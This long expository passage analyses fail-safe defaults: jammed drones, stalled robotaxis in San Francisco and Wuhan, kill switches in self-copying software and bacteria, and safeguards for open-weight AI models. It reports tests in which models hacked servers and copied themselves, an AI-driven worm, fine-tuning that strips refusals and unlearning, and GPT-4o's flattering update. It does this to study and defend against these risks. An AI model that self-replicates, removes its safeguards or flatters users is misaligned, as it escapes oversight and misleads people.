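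Jamming makes it harder to choose a default for an attack drone, because the enemy decides when contact ends. If jammed drones return to base, the enemy can turn back an attack with a transmitter and may learn where the base is. If they circle, the enemy can keep jamming them until their fuel runs out. If they carry on and choose their own targets, jamming achieves less, but civilians are then protected only by the limits the commander set on target, area, time and number. Designers therefore have a military reason to choose the default that leaves people with the least control. The American directive on autonomous weapons is one check on this, because it ordinarily requires senior approval for such a drone.

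### San Francisco's blackout

Driverless taxis can also lose contact while their radios work, if nobody is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, and they wait for the reply.

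The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In a later filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) gave a timeline. Some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

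This is how a queue behaves when demand passes the number of requests that staff can handle. Suppose they can answer μ requests a minute and λ arrive. While λ is comfortably below μ, hardly anyone waits. Once λ is larger, the backlog grows steadily, and after t minutes a new request has to wait about

(λ − μ)t/μ minutes.

If staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 30 arrive, the wait reaches 15 minutes after half an hour. Waymo has not published its actual figures, and at a city hearing in March 2026 it declined to disclose how many remote workers it had for each car. But a backlog growing this way would explain why the blackout caused little trouble until the sixth hour, when it caused a great deal.

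Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, seems to have confused stops with cars when it described the event as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. It also reported that people had to retrieve cars on at least 63 occasions, which fits Waymo's percentage. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire.

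Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks. That may have worsened the delays, but Waymo attributes them to the backlog. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

The rule that cars should ask before crossing was sensible for a small fleet. Let e be the amount by which asking reduces the chance of a crash, K the harm a crash would do, w the harm from each minute of blocking the road, and t the expected wait. Asking is worthwhile if

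eK > wt.

If the extra safety is worth two minutes of blocked road, a car should send a query when the answer takes ten seconds but not when it takes 15 minutes. Waymo's cars followed the same rule in both conditions. The company described the rule as a precaution from its early deployment that it was now adapting to the size of its fleet. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a product manager explained that Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need not send a query at each dark traffic light. This fix would not help cars that had also lost their data connection, because they could not receive the message.

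Stopping also did more harm because many cars stopped at once. Stanford CIS, a law school centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so that staff might have to free them in a particular order. Designers can miss this problem if they consider only one car when judging a default.

### A hundred cars in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, central China, according to a traffic officer cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The taxis belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese company Baidu. Some stopped in the middle lanes of elevated ring roads, and other vehicles hit several of them from behind. Police reported no injuries.

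The cause was probably a lost connection. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published a hundred days after the outage, states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk" routine that stopped them where they were. One car played a recorded message citing a network issue. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication failure was more likely than a fault in the driving software (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026). But Baidu had still not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

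If that explanation is right, the default worked as designed and still left people in danger. A passenger could open the door, but getting out meant stepping into moving traffic. Zhu thought the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. At least one car could still move, and it left the main carriageway after its emergency call system responded. Its journey took nearly two hours instead of 20 minutes.

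China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences after the outage (Gioino, 2026). In August the government published its first compulsory safety standard for such cars, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to TechNode. The version submitted for approval in June required a car to rely on its own systems to handle the situation if communication is unstable or remote help fails. Models already approved will have until August 2028 to comply (Internet Info Agency, 2026).

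Apollo Go returned to three districts of Wuhan in August, after about four months away. FintecDaily described the districts as suburban, with simpler roads and less traffic. A stop on such roads is less dangerous than one on a ring road, whatever Baidu changed in the cars.

Even a passive limit such as a flat battery can leave a car in a bad place. Several Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July in 2026, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026).

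### Choosing a default

A good default puts the agent in a state that is harmless in its actual surroundings. Designers may misjudge those surroundings if they picture an ordinary day, because the events that break communications also change the conditions around the agent. Suppose emergencies fill one hour in every 1,000, and a car loses contact in one in five emergency hours but only one in 10,000 ordinary hours. In a million hours of driving, it will lose contact about 200 times during emergencies and 100 times otherwise, so about two-thirds of the losses will happen during emergencies, which make up only 0.1% of its driving.

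If a stop does one unit of harm on an ordinary day and 50 in an emergency, and two-thirds of lost contacts happen in emergencies, the average harm per lost contact is about 34 units. Designers who averaged over all hours of driving would expect about 1 unit, an underestimate of more than thirtyfold. They should therefore test the vehicle's default response to lost contact with the traffic lights out, the roads full and the rest of the fleet stopped.

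The agent also needs to recognise lost contact correctly, even when someone is trying to deceive it. Digital signatures can prevent an attacker from forging orders, but nothing in a message can prove that a later silence is accidental, because anyone with a strong enough transmitter can jam the link. Makers can only make a false silence harder to create or less rewarding. A second channel, such as a satellite link beside a cellular one, forces an attacker to jam both. A longer countdown forces the attacker to jam for longer, but also leaves the agent unsupervised for longer. Cassini could wait for days, but a car on a ring road may have only seconds. Where the countdown has to be short, makers need to consider who would gain by triggering the default. For example, a robber with a cheap jammer could stop a delivery robot that halts whenever its link fails.

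An agent can avoid some of these difficulties by reaching a harmless state in stages. A car that loses contact could finish crossing the junction, drive slowly to the roadside and then stop. To do that, it has to drive competently without help, possibly with the same damaged sensor or faulty software that made it call for help. Makers could rank several places to stop and have the car use the best one it can still reach, stopping in its lane only as a last resort.

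The agent also needs a way to restore contact that does not depend on whatever has failed. Cassini could try a spare radio, Voyager 2 had a reset that needed no message from Earth, and the Fire Scout's operators had a second control station. The taxi companies' arrangements were weaker. During San Francisco's blackout, dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and in one case emergency workers waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The surge that delayed help for the cars also delayed the hotline. According to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), one passenger in Wuhan pressed the emergency button repeatedly, was cut off each time, and needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service by phone.

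## Limits on programs and organisms that copy themselves

Microbes and some programs copy themselves, so a single one that outlives its limit can leave a whole population behind. A land mine whose timer fails is still only one mine, so a failure rate that would be excellent for a minefield may be far too high for bacteria.

### One survivor in 100,000

Suppose that each of n copies carries a limit that fails with probability f, and that the failures are independent. The expected number of survivors is nf, and the chance of at least one is

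1 − (1 − f)ⁿ ≈ 1 − exp(−nf).

With 100,000 copies and a limit that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in each copy, makers should expect one survivor on average, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. Lowering that chance to 5% requires a limit that fails only about once in two million copies.

What happens next depends on R, the average number of further copies that each copy makes. If R is below 1, the survivor's line dies out after an expected total, counting the survivor itself, of

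1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

If R is above 1, the sum has no limit and the line can grow until it runs out of room, though it may still die out early by chance. The last column of this table assumes that the number of copies each member of the line makes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random events.

| R | Expected total from one survivor | Chance that its line never dies out |
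|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 |
| 1.1 | No limit | 18% |
| 1.5 | No limit | 58% |
| 2 | No limit | 80% |

If R is 2, the original 100,000 copies have about a 55% chance of leaving at least one line that grows back. A line that doubled every three days would reach 100,000 again in about seven weeks. If R is 0.9, even a hundred survivors would lead to only about 1,000 copies in total.

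Defenders can sometimes lower R without touching any of the copies. A computer worm is a malicious program that copies itself between machines. In 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). Conventional worms like this rely on a fixed set of software flaws, so people can interrupt their spread by repairing those flaws. Suppose each copy would make R₀ more if no machine had the repair. Installing the repair on a share p of machines lowers R to R₀(1 − p), which is below 1 when p exceeds 1 − 1/R₀. If R₀ is 5, defenders need to repair more than 80% of machines. The repair for WannaCry's flaw had been available for months before the worm struck, but too many machines still lacked it.

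### Limits that the copies carry

Developers can also build a limit into a self-copying program. One such limit is a hop count, a number that each copy sets one lower than its parent's. A copy whose count is zero makes no more copies. If the original starts at ten and every program makes two copies, at most 2,047 programs can exist, including the original. A quota limits the total more directly. If the original is allowed 100 copies, it must divide that allowance among the copies it makes, so the total cannot exceed 100 however quickly they multiply.

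An end date stops every copy on the same day, but how many exist by then depends on how fast they spread. If the number of copies doubled every three days, a single program would become about 1,000 copies after 30 days and about a million after 60.

One of these limits can fail fairly often without much harm if each new copy faces it afresh, but a single failure that descendants inherit may be enough to restore the population. Suppose R is 2 and one computer in 1,000 has a clock stuck in the past. A copy on such a computer will keep copying after its end date, but 999 in 1,000 of its new copies will land on computers with correct clocks and stop at once. Its line therefore has an effective R of only 0.002 and soon dies out. If somebody has instead deleted the date check from that copy, all its descendants lack the check too, and R stays at 2.

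### Kill switches in microbes

Biologists have measured inherited failures in engineered bacteria. Such bacteria could serve as live vaccines, treat disease from inside the gut or clean up pollution, and their makers want them to die if they escape or once their work is done. A kill switch is a set of added genes that kills the cell under chosen conditions, such as a change in temperature or the presence of a certain chemical.

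*Biocontainment efficacy redefined* warns that an escape rate of zero may be impossible to achieve or guarantee. The US National Institutes of Health suggests an escape rate of at most one cell in 100 million. Researchers have reached one in 10 billion by combining several methods that restrict growth. But in a vat of a trillion bacteria, about 10,000 would survive at the suggested limit and about 100 at the lower rate.

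The escape rate can also rise with time. *Genetically stable kill-switch using “demon and angel” expression construct of essential genes* explains that the toxic genes in a kill switch leak slightly and harm the cell even when the switch is off. A mutant with a broken switch avoids this harm, grows faster, and eventually takes over. If a share x of the cells have broken switches at the start, and these cells grow faster by a fraction s in each generation, they will make up half the population after about

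ln(1/x)/ln(1 + s) generations.

If one cell in a million can escape the switch at the start, and such cells leave 5% more descendants per generation than the rest, they become the majority after about 283 generations, or six days for bacteria that divide every half hour. A test on the first day would therefore miss that most cells could escape a week later. Makers need to test a switch after as many generations as the organism will go through in use.

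Reducing the leak delays this takeover but does not remove mutants that arise by chance. *A genetic toolkit and gene switches to limit Mycoplasma growth* describes a switch that leaked so little that there was no significant selection against cells carrying it. When the researchers triggered the switch with a chemical, some cells still survived, and the most common mutations in the survivors had broken essential parts of the switch. Triggering a kill switch strongly selects for such mutants because it kills every cell in which the switch works.

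The same researchers added a second copy of the switch and saw no growth over the period they reported. If each copy breaks independently in one cell in a million, both will break in one cell in a trillion. The vat would then contain about one survivor instead of a million.

That calculation fails if a single mutation can defeat both copies. *Towards the development of a CRISPR-Cas9 based kill switch for Saccharomyces cerevisiae* notes that yeast cells can become immune to the substance meant to kill them. Ten copies of the same switch would be no better than one against such a cell. Similarly, one fault could disable both the M85 bomblet's impact fuze and its backup timer. *From Microbial Switches to Metabolic Sensors* recommends combining different kinds of switches and considers redundancy underused, but it also observes that simpler circuits tend to be more stable. Each extra switch may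 burden the cell, which gives mutants that lose the switch a larger advantage.

*Genetically stable CRISPR-based kill switches for engineered microbes* reports a promising combination of redundant kill switches in a probiotic strain of *E. coli* and a closely related strain supplied as a competitor. The switches use CRISPR, a molecular system that can cut DNA at a chosen sequence. One switch killed the bacteria inside the guts of mice in response to a chemical. Another, which also responded to temperature, killed them after excretion as well. The competitor probably lowers R for any survivors because it leaves them less room to grow.

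*From Microbial Switches to Metabolic Sensors* reports that the reduction in the mouse gut was more than 100,000-fold. This is hard to compare with the suggested limit of one in 100 million because biologists have no standard way to measure escape. The yeast study lists four terms in use, including "escape frequency" and "fraction viable". *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria* concludes that if a single gene controls the switch, escape mutants are almost certain to appear in a population large enough to treat a field.

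Biologists can also make a cell depend on a nutrient that is rare in nature. This is a passive limit, like a mine's battery. A random mutation can easily break a kill switch, but it is much less likely to give a cell the ability to make a nutrient it lacks. The limit fails wherever the surroundings supply the nutrient, and the makers have to pay for the nutrient during production.

### Software usually copies exactly

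If copies vary and pass on their variations, copying favours those whose limit has broken, because those with a working limit stop copying themselves. This happens even if nobody intends it and the copies have no wish to survive.

Bacteria meet both conditions, but ordinary software hardly varies. A computer can copy a file exactly and check that the copy matches. A random error in a program is also more likely to crash it than to remove its end date and leave the rest working. A limit in an exactly copied program could therefore last through far more generations than a kill switch in bacteria.

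A drawback of exact copying is that every copy shares any mistake in the limit. Suppose there is a one in 100,000 chance that the programmers wrote the wrong end date. The expected number of survivors among 100,000 copies is still one, as it would be if each copy had an independent one in 100,000 chance of surviving. But with a shared end date, there is a one in 100,000 chance that all the copies survive, and otherwise none do.

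Software varies when people edit it, as they often do with copies of published AI models. AI agents can also introduce variation by writing text that later copies read. In tests at Anthropic, small models left notes for their successors, and the success rate at setting up a working model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). Notes like these can pass a change to later generations while the weights stay the same.

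An agent could lose a limit in the same way. Suppose that each agent summarises its instructions for the next, and that one summary in 1,000 leaves out the end date. Among 2,047 copies, about two would receive such a summary directly, and their descendants would inherit the omission. Makers can guard against this by copying the instructions word for word, or by enforcing the limit outside the agent, where it stays the same even if the copies change. Guan and colleagues enforced limits from outside when they tested a worm driven by an AI model. They kept it in an isolated virtual network, where the software hosting the virtual machines controlled the connections.

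### Whether AI agents can copy themselves to new machines

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on tasks they would need to complete to copy themselves without help, such as obtaining computing power. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of these tasks, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. But it judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tasks are simplified and tested separately, and AISI does not treat success on all of them as proof that a model could carry out the whole process.

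In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instructed four open-weight models to break into a server and set up a working copy of themselves there. Excluding runs in which a model refused, success rates ranged from 0% to 33%. In one trial, a model copied itself across three machines in succession, in three countries, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The servers were easy targets, each with a single known type of flaw and no further defences.

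One of the models succeeded in 19% of its runs. If each copy could try only one such server, R would be 0.19 and a line of copies would average about 1.2 members. With six equally easy servers per copy, R would be about 1.1. The number of poorly protected machines a model can reach therefore matters as much as its skill. Success fell along the chain, to 9% at the second machine and 6% at the third, though each machine had a different flaw.

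Guan and colleagues tested their worm on a network of 33 machines with common weaknesses. Over 15 runs of seven days each, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines and reached up to seven generations. It also exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training ended. Patching one flaw would slow such a worm less than it would a conventional one, because the worm can look for another way in.

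In the most recent assessment, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that models small enough to run on household devices could complete many of the steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, completed the whole process in a simplified test and reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match this by the end of 2026. They think a self-replicating model would spread slowly, doubling over days, but would be difficult to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

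Household hardware is a severe constraint for now. Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that Anthropic's researchers ran one model across 15 television boxes, and it produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second. At that speed, it would need about an hour to write 1,000 words.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, objected that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". Nolan reports his reasons: the researchers' own software started the models, the models had explicit orders to spread, and the target devices required no login. The orders matter little to a test of ability, since a criminal could give the same ones. The missing login matters much more, because R depends on how many real devices lack one too. Anthropic's researchers accept that the missing login makes their results an upper bound, and Saxton quotes them as saying "We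 don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Developers now give self-copying less weight in their release decisions. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's policy originally listed it among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, but that the 2026 version dropped it. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release.

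## Safeguards built into model weights before they are published

Two companies tried to withdraw an AI model within about a year of each other, and only the company that had kept the model's weights private succeeded.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a timeline for the GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively. The company began rolling it out on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Staff monitored its use and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and ended the episode about five days after the rollout began.

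OpenAI's tests before launch had not caught the fault. The automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured flattery, so the company went ahead with the launch.

Microsoft moved faster than OpenAI but still failed to withdraw a model it had published. In April 2024 its researchers released the model WizardLM-2 and deleted it within hours because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had by then downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models. The team said in its 16 April apology, which Android Authority reproduces, that it had not released a model for months and did not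 know the new procedure well.

A developer that publishes weights therefore needs safeguards that can withstand people who alter those weights.

### Trained refusals

Developers commonly train a model to refuse dangerous requests. This changes how the model tends to respond but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so further training can reverse it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, warns that a small number of harmful examples can be enough. Users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes research in which this happened when people adapted a model for ordinary purposes, and standard tests often missed the change.

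Some developers also supply a separate program that screens requests and answers. It helps honest users avoid accidents, but anyone who runs the model can leave it out.

A safeguard that people can remove may be worth much less than its test results suggest. In the earlier example of a gain of 10 against a loss of 500, an onboard check made the release worth 4.0. If somebody has removed the check in a share t of the bad cases, the value falls to

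4.0 − 20t,

which is negative once t exceeds 20%. People who intend harm have the most reason to remove a safeguard, so t could easily be higher than that.

Only one skilled team needs to strip a model's safeguards, because it can publish the altered model for everyone else to use. If this takes $1,000 of labour and computing, and 10,000 people download the altered model, the cost is ten cents per person. Removing safeguards also becomes more dangerous as models improve. Concordia AI and Z.AI cite evidence that the gap in dangerous abilities between models with and without safeguards widens as models get larger.

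### Training that resists further training

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble the internal activity that dangerous text produces while keeping its activity on harmless text unchanged. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activity to draw out unwanted behaviour, then trains the model against that behaviour. Related methods, known as unlearning, try to remove particular knowledge from a model.

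Outside tests have been discouraging. Casper and colleagues found that the leading methods of tamper-resistant unlearning withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. The two figures are compatible because each step uses a small batch of examples and training can reuse the same examples many times.

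Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* that unlearning makes a forbidden answer less likely now but does not control how quickly new training would make it likely again. They took a small model that had never seen certain facts about 20 authors, applied existing unlearning methods to it, and then taught it facts about those authors. A measure of how much the model could reproduce rose from 0.032 to 0.257 with one method and from 0.112 to 0.326 with another.

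They also found that a short rehearsal could partly predict which of the model's internal units later training would change most. When they blocked learning in the top 10% of those units, the model learned about 24% less. The reduction is modest, and the researchers enforced the block during training, which no developer can do once the weights are public. Their proposed method, gradient sealing, is meant to build a similar effect into the weights by pushing the relevant units into a range where training hardly changes them. They report that it resists fine-tuning better than existing unlearning methods in several model families.

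### Leaving dangerous material out

Further training can quickly restore knowledge that a model has only suppressed, but it has to teach from scratch whatever the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether keeping knowledge out of a model makes a lasting safeguard. They trained several models from the beginning, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

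One model was trained on all the text. For the others, a program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list connected with biological threats. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main training set and 9% of those in a smaller set used at the end of training. A looser filter passed the flagged documents in the smaller set to a second program, which assessed their content and restored nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

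O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice questions about subjects close to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. The options alone can reveal the answer to such questions. Always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the original set, whereas random guessing would score 25%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects.

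Researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about the subjects filtered out of their training data, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with only the earlier kinds of safeguard. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

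This is still a small attack in absolute terms. It used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training and took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They expect good training text to be scarcer than computing power, since their dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering also collects much of that text in one place, so developers have to guard the text they remove. O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the text they filtered out.

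Filtered models still answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, which matters for AI agents that can search the web. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other, but no combination withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the passage without the model's help.

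Filtering training data seems to work for knowledge but much less well for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to provoke. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, while a general tendency such as rudeness or obedience does not depend on particular documents. If they are right, no filter would have prevented GPT-4o's flattery.

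Some knowledge is also too useful to leave out. Bengio and colleagues give the example of programming, which is among a model's most valuable skills but also helps people attack computers. A developer could hardly sell a good general assistant that can't code, though it could sell one that lacks some knowledge of virology.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching filtered models false information about the dangerous subjects. This failed and often raised the models' test scores, possibly because the false documents still taught them the vocabulary. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success by filtering out medical text, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and also training the model at intervals to get worse at predicting it. A model with a billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with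 filtering alone.

### The dispute over filtering

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the result on filtering in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Many different sets of weights make a model give exactly the same answers, just as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both make 12, but fine-tuning can change one set faster than another. A filtered model might therefore seem to resist training partly because of which set its developer happened to use, and an attacker could easily convert the model to another set before fine-tuning it.

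They tested this on the models that O'Brien and colleagues had published. The table shows accuracy after 293 training updates, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Questions used in training | New questions | Updates to reach 60% on the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as published | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as published | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, converted to train faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
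| Unfiltered, converted to train slower | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

On the questions used in training, conversion removed all of the filtered model's disadvantage. The last row counts equally against filtering, because an unfiltered model that learned from all the dangerous text appears to resist training better than a filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once researchers allow for the form of the weights.

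The experiment supports only a weaker conclusion. On new questions, which are better evidence of knowledge, conversion closed only about 60% of the gap between the two published models. The main comparison was also between a filtered model that the researchers had sped up and an unfiltered one at its original speed. An attacker could convert either, so if the unfiltered model can also be made faster, filtering may keep some of its advantage. And 293 updates are few compared with the 10,000 steps in the original tests. Some of the improvement could also reflect skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge.

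Their theoretical argument is more convincing. They ask whether a developer could guarantee slow relearning by proving that a model contains no information about a subject, and a tiny example shows that it could not. Suppose the input X is either 1 or −1, and the right answer is always X. A model answers aX, and its developer publishes it with a = 0. Its answer is always 0, so it reveals nothing about the right one. But its error is

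½(a − 1)²,

which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One training step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model then gets everything right.

Real models are far more complicated, and Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can still slow an attack. They argue that a guarantee also needs a limit on how fast the attacker's training can proceed. Until somebody can prove such a limit, a figure like 10,000 steps describes one attack on one form of the model. The same caution applies to Glarou and Jaggi's factor of 20, and repeating their test on converted versions of the model would be a good check. O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply by early December 2026.

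### Assuming the safeguards will fail

A developer can assume that somebody will remove these safeguards and decide whether to publish without relying on them. Before release, it fine-tunes its own model for misuse, measures how dangerous the result is, and compares that with what people can already get elsewhere. It publishes only if the worst version would add little risk.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers adapted gpt-oss for biological and cyber misuse and compared the results with other open and closed models before the company published the weights. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend such a test before every open release of a model near the frontier, and sort the results into three zones. Green means the developer may publish the weights because even altered versions of the model would pose broadly acceptable risks. Yellow means restricted or gradual release, and red means no release until the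 developer has re-evaluated the model. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer cannot withdraw it, and only measures outside the model can help, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The test assumes that the developer's team can do at least as well as future attackers. Concordia AI and Z.AI say simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound on what outsiders could extract. O'Brien and colleagues more cautiously note that any such test gives only a lower bound on the worst case, since a different attack might work better. Published weights stay available for years while fine-tuning methods improve, so a model that narrowly passes today may fail against later methods. Developers should leave a margin for this, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for this reason sets a lower threshold for dangerous abilities in open models than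 in hosted ones.

Comparing each model with what is already available creates another problem, because every release raises the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each add 5% to the risk, every developer can call its own contribution small, but the total rises by

1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 63%.

Developers could guard against this by also measuring each model against a fixed reference, such as the tools available in a particular year, but their competitors would not have to do the same. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company may publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, and that the industry has no common standard for the decision.

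### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can move from a hosted model to a public download in several steps and pause at each one. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026, citing the risk of misuse. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered the model through an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from the company itself and shows that a commercial developer can release a model this way, but it does not show how many faults the process caught.

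Hosting a model before releasing its weights would probably expose flattery like GPT-4o's within days. It would reveal much less about how the model withstands tampering, because API customers cannot freely alter the weights. The developer therefore still needs to run the worst-case tampering test, however long it hosts the model.

Giving the weights to approved researchers before everybody else helps with that, since they can study the model's internal workings and try to break its safeguards. But each recipient might also leak the file. If 100 groups receive it and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

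1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With ten groups it is just under 10%. A developer that wants to still be able to cancel a release should give out few copies, or let researchers work on machines it controls.

Licence terms are a weaker restriction, because they let the developer sue violators it can identify but don't stop the model from running. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, for example, but reports alleged that people had used them for Chinese military purposes.

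### Weights that need permission to run

Some researchers want to publish models in a form that people can use on their own computers but cannot freely alter or copy. The developer converts the original weights W into a restricted version W′, which gives the same answers but is supposed to hide W.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, criticize such schemes for relying on informal claims. They define security through a game in which the developer trains a model with weights W, converts them and releases the converted weights W′. An attacker wins by recovering W or a close enough approximation. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. In stricter games, the attacker wins by running the model faster than the developer intended, or by telling which of two original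 models a restricted version came from.

Yang and colleagues then examined TaylorMLP, a prominent scheme that replaces some of the weights with coefficients from which a computer can still calculate the model's answers. The scheme slows the model, typically by up to eight times, so that the developer can reserve full speed for authorised users. The researchers recovered the original weights, so TaylorMLP failed the easiest of the three games.

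Even if the weights were perfectly hidden, anyone who could run the model could collect its answers and train another model to imitate them. Established cryptographic methods can provably keep weights secret, but they make a model run orders of magnitude slower, which is too slow for everyday use of large models.

A developer could also encrypt the weights and have the chip decrypt them only after an authorised party supplies a key. If the keys expired, the developer could withdraw a published model by refusing to renew them, whereas the proposed chip licences would switch off a whole chip. Concordia AI and Z.AI call such methods promising but note that nobody has shown them working on a frontier model. They would also have to be more secure than chip licences, because a person who extracted one decrypted set of weights could give it to everybody, while defeating a licence gives a person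 the use of only one chip.

Another proposal is for developers to train selected abilities into separate modules and leave those modules out of the published model. An attacker could not recover a missing module by disabling a safeguard, but might be able to replace it through further training. So far researchers have demonstrated this approach only on a small scale.

### What open weights are worth

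A key that expires would restore some of the developer's control, because the model would stop working if the developer declined to renew the key. But it would also take away users' independence from the developer, which is one reason many people want open weights. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company. A ministry can keep using one after a foreign supplier raises or otherwise changes its prices, or after the supplier's government changes its policy.

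Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study them, which allowed Rosati and colleagues to challenge the main result about a year later. Much research on how models work internally also needs access to the weights, which an API does not provide. People who defend computer networks can adapt an open model to their own systems and run it during an attack without depending on an outside company.

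The wider economic benefits are harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues report that GitHub hosted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, with many new contributors in Asia, Africa and Latin America. They have to rely on studies of open-source software and open science for the effect on national income, and those findings may not apply to AI models.

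Bengio and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The developers of the original models cannot repair those copies. Even when a developer fixes an unintentional flaw, the correction reaches only the people who choose to install it, and any product built on the old version may still have the flaw.

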